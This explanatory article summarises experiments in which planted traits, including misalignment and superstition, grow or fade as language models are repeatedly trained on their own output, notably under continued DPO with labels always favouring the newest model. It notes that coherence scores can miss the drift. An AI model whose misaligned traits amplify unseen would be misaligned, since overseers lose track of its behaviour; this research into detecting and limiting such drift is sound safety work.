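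In supervised fine-tuning, each cycle normally retrained the initial model on the latest model's answers. Traits usually faded or stayed level. In one setting, "lucky" grew when the seed dataset had 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when it had 26. With enough data, traits could persist for 20 cycles without growing. The researchers also repeated settings in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too.

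In the document-training experiments, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate the web text that later models learn from. The researchers tested three traits on four models: bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes in the amount of data often removed the effect.

These results mostly agree with iterated learning, even though the traits rarely grew. Each restart gives the new model the initial model's prior, which makes mystical or superstitious advice unlikely. A planted trait should therefore fade, but more slowly when each generation trains on more examples. The theory predicts growth for habits that the initial model already favours. The few cases in which a planted trait grew fit this account less easily, and the same is true of a result from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025). *Bias Amplification*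 reports that GPT-2's text leaned further to the political right as the model repeatedly trained on its own output, even when the researchers prevented model collapse.

### Continued and restarted DPO

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, which they tested on four of the traits using Qwen3 4B Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In the first cycle, the chosen answers were 100 examples of the trait, and the rejected ones were the initial model's answers to the same prompts. In later cycles, the newest model wrote the chosen answers, and the initial model still wrote the rejected ones. Each cycle made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs, with β between 0.025 and 0.4. The reference policy was the model from the start of that cycle.

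When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, bliss grew strongly and "lucky" grew in most settings. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Early models scored close to the initial model, which made the trait hard to detect, but in some runs it later became extreme.

When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, where the score rose only slightly and stopped rising after the second cycle. That run also suggests that extra training alone does not explain why continued models changed more. By the fourth cycle, a continued model has trained on about four times as many pairs as a restarted one, but the restarted model changed little even with 600 pairs, as many as in five ordinary cycles of 120.

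In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting. They found no significant amplification, so continuing from the last model was not enough by itself to make the trait grow in that test.

### A label that always favours the newest model

How the researchers labelled the pairs explains much of the difference. They always marked the newest model's answer as preferred without comparing it to the other, so no judge could reject answers whose style had become absurd. The rule was meant to imitate users who consistently prefer the latest model.

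If π with the subscript t − 1 is the newest model and π₀ the initial one, the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits these labels is, apart from a constant for each prompt,

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This rewards any trait that appears more often in the newest model's writing than in the initial model's. The reward increases as the trait spreads, unlike the reward from a judge with a fixed taste.

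Let s be the amount by which the trait's log-odds already exceed their initial value. At the exact optimum, the log-odds are s/β above those of the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a cycle that continues from the current model would therefore multiply s by 11, and one that restarts from the initial model would multiply it by 10. The trait didn't grow that fast after restarts, so those runs must have stopped far short of the optimum, which is unsurprising after one pass over so few pairs.

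If each cycle instead covers 5% of the distance to the optimum, continuing multiplies s by 1.5 and restarting halves it. The table shows what happens to a trait that appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 12% of the seeded model's.

| After cycle | Continued from the last model | Restarted from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 24% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 53% | 10.0% |
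| 8 | 95% | 10.0% |

The numbers are invented, but the scores in the continued runs followed a similar pattern, changing little at first and then climbing. The same calculation suggests that a fixed reference policy would not have slowed the growth much. If training continued from the last model but used the initial model as the reference, s would still grow by a factor of 1.45 per cycle, because the chosen answers keep changing. Roe and colleagues changed the starting checkpoint and the reference policy together, so we can't use their results to test this.

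In another version, the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model. "Lucky" again grew reliably. The rejected answers can therefore come from an earlier model with only slightly less of the trait, even if the difference is too small to show in the scores.

The 5% calculation does not fit this version, because it predicts that each step would be half the size of the one before and the trait would soon level off. The optimizer, AdamW, may be the reason. It rescales its steps so that a faint but consistent difference can move the model almost as far as a strong one. If so, continued training would keep adding steps of similar size, while each restart would return the model to its starting point and allow only one such step.

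Both versions still treated the newer model's answer as the better one. In the usual form of iterated DPO, the latest model writes both answers, so the label can't depend on which model is newer. The experiment is closer to DRIFT, where the model's new answers were always labelled as better. The experiment shows how fast a trait can grow when the labels always favour it, but doesn't measure how often a real judge would favour it.

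### Short sentences and high coherence scores

In most of the DPO runs where "lucky" grew, GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as fairly coherent. But in the DPO run whose text the researchers examined most closely, the average sentence length in characters had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. One sample, from a bliss model trained at β = 0.1 on 120 pairs per cycle, is a string of short sentences meant to reassure a panicking reader, including "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The sentences are grammatical but so repetitive that they convey very little.

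Variety at first increased. The researchers measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer:

$$\exp\left( -\text{average log-probability per token} \right)$$

If the average token has a probability of one quarter, the branching factor is about 4. The branching factor rose in every "lucky" run where the trait grew, so the models weren't just repeating one memorized answer. In three runs with many pairs and small β, it dropped sharply after the second or third cycle, and coherence also fell. Because the branching factor measures only the choice of tokens, it could rise while the answers became more alike in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern with counts of distinct word sequences.

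When a trait grew, supervised and document training damaged the text more than DPO did. One "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum trait score by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this trade-off between trait strength and coherence as a natural protection, since a developer is unlikely to release a model that writes this way. They consider DPO the most worrying of the three methods because it partly avoids the trade-off. A developer who checked only a DPO model's coherence score could miss the change in its writing, but measuring sentence length would have revealed it.

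### How far the results extend

All the DPO experiments Roe and colleagues describe used one small model and at most a few hundred pairs per cycle. Commercial systems train on far more varied prompts, most of which give a trait like superstition little chance to appear. The researchers chose open-ended requests for advice because such prompts bring the traits out, and their seed examples were extreme. Those choices probably made the traits more likely to grow than in an ordinary training run.

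The scores are also noisy because each trait is tested with only twelve prompts. One answer going from the lowest score to the highest raises the average by about 8 points, so two such answers are enough to pass the 15-point threshold. A trait needs to pass it in only one cycle, so longer runs have more chances to pass by luck. Some of the 12 cases in document training may therefore be noise. The growth in continued DPO is harder to explain as noise, because it occurred across many settings and often continued from cycle to cycle.

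### What restarting costs

Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another, because restarting from the initial model largely kept traits from growing. But a restart also removes improvements. If a model became better at following instructions over five rounds before a restart, it has to relearn this from the sixth round's pairs. Roe and colleagues measured traits and coherence but no useful skills, so their results don't show how much improvement a restart would lose.

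Developers can instead carry improvements forward in the data, for example by keeping all the preference pairs and training the initial model on the whole collection each round. The judge's preferences then don't accumulate, because the reference policy stays fixed. But each round repeats all the earlier batches, so over ten rounds the developer trains on 55 batches instead of 10, and most of the pairs come from older models.

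A restarted model can also be trained on its predecessor's answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, but this too carries habits forward. Guo and colleagues restarted the model in each of ten generations, yet rare constructions kept disappearing. Restarting therefore works best when the new training data do not come mainly from the previous model.

Roe and colleagues also propose supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated set of good writing between rounds of DPO. This would pull the model back toward those examples without discarding everything it had learned, but they have not tested it.
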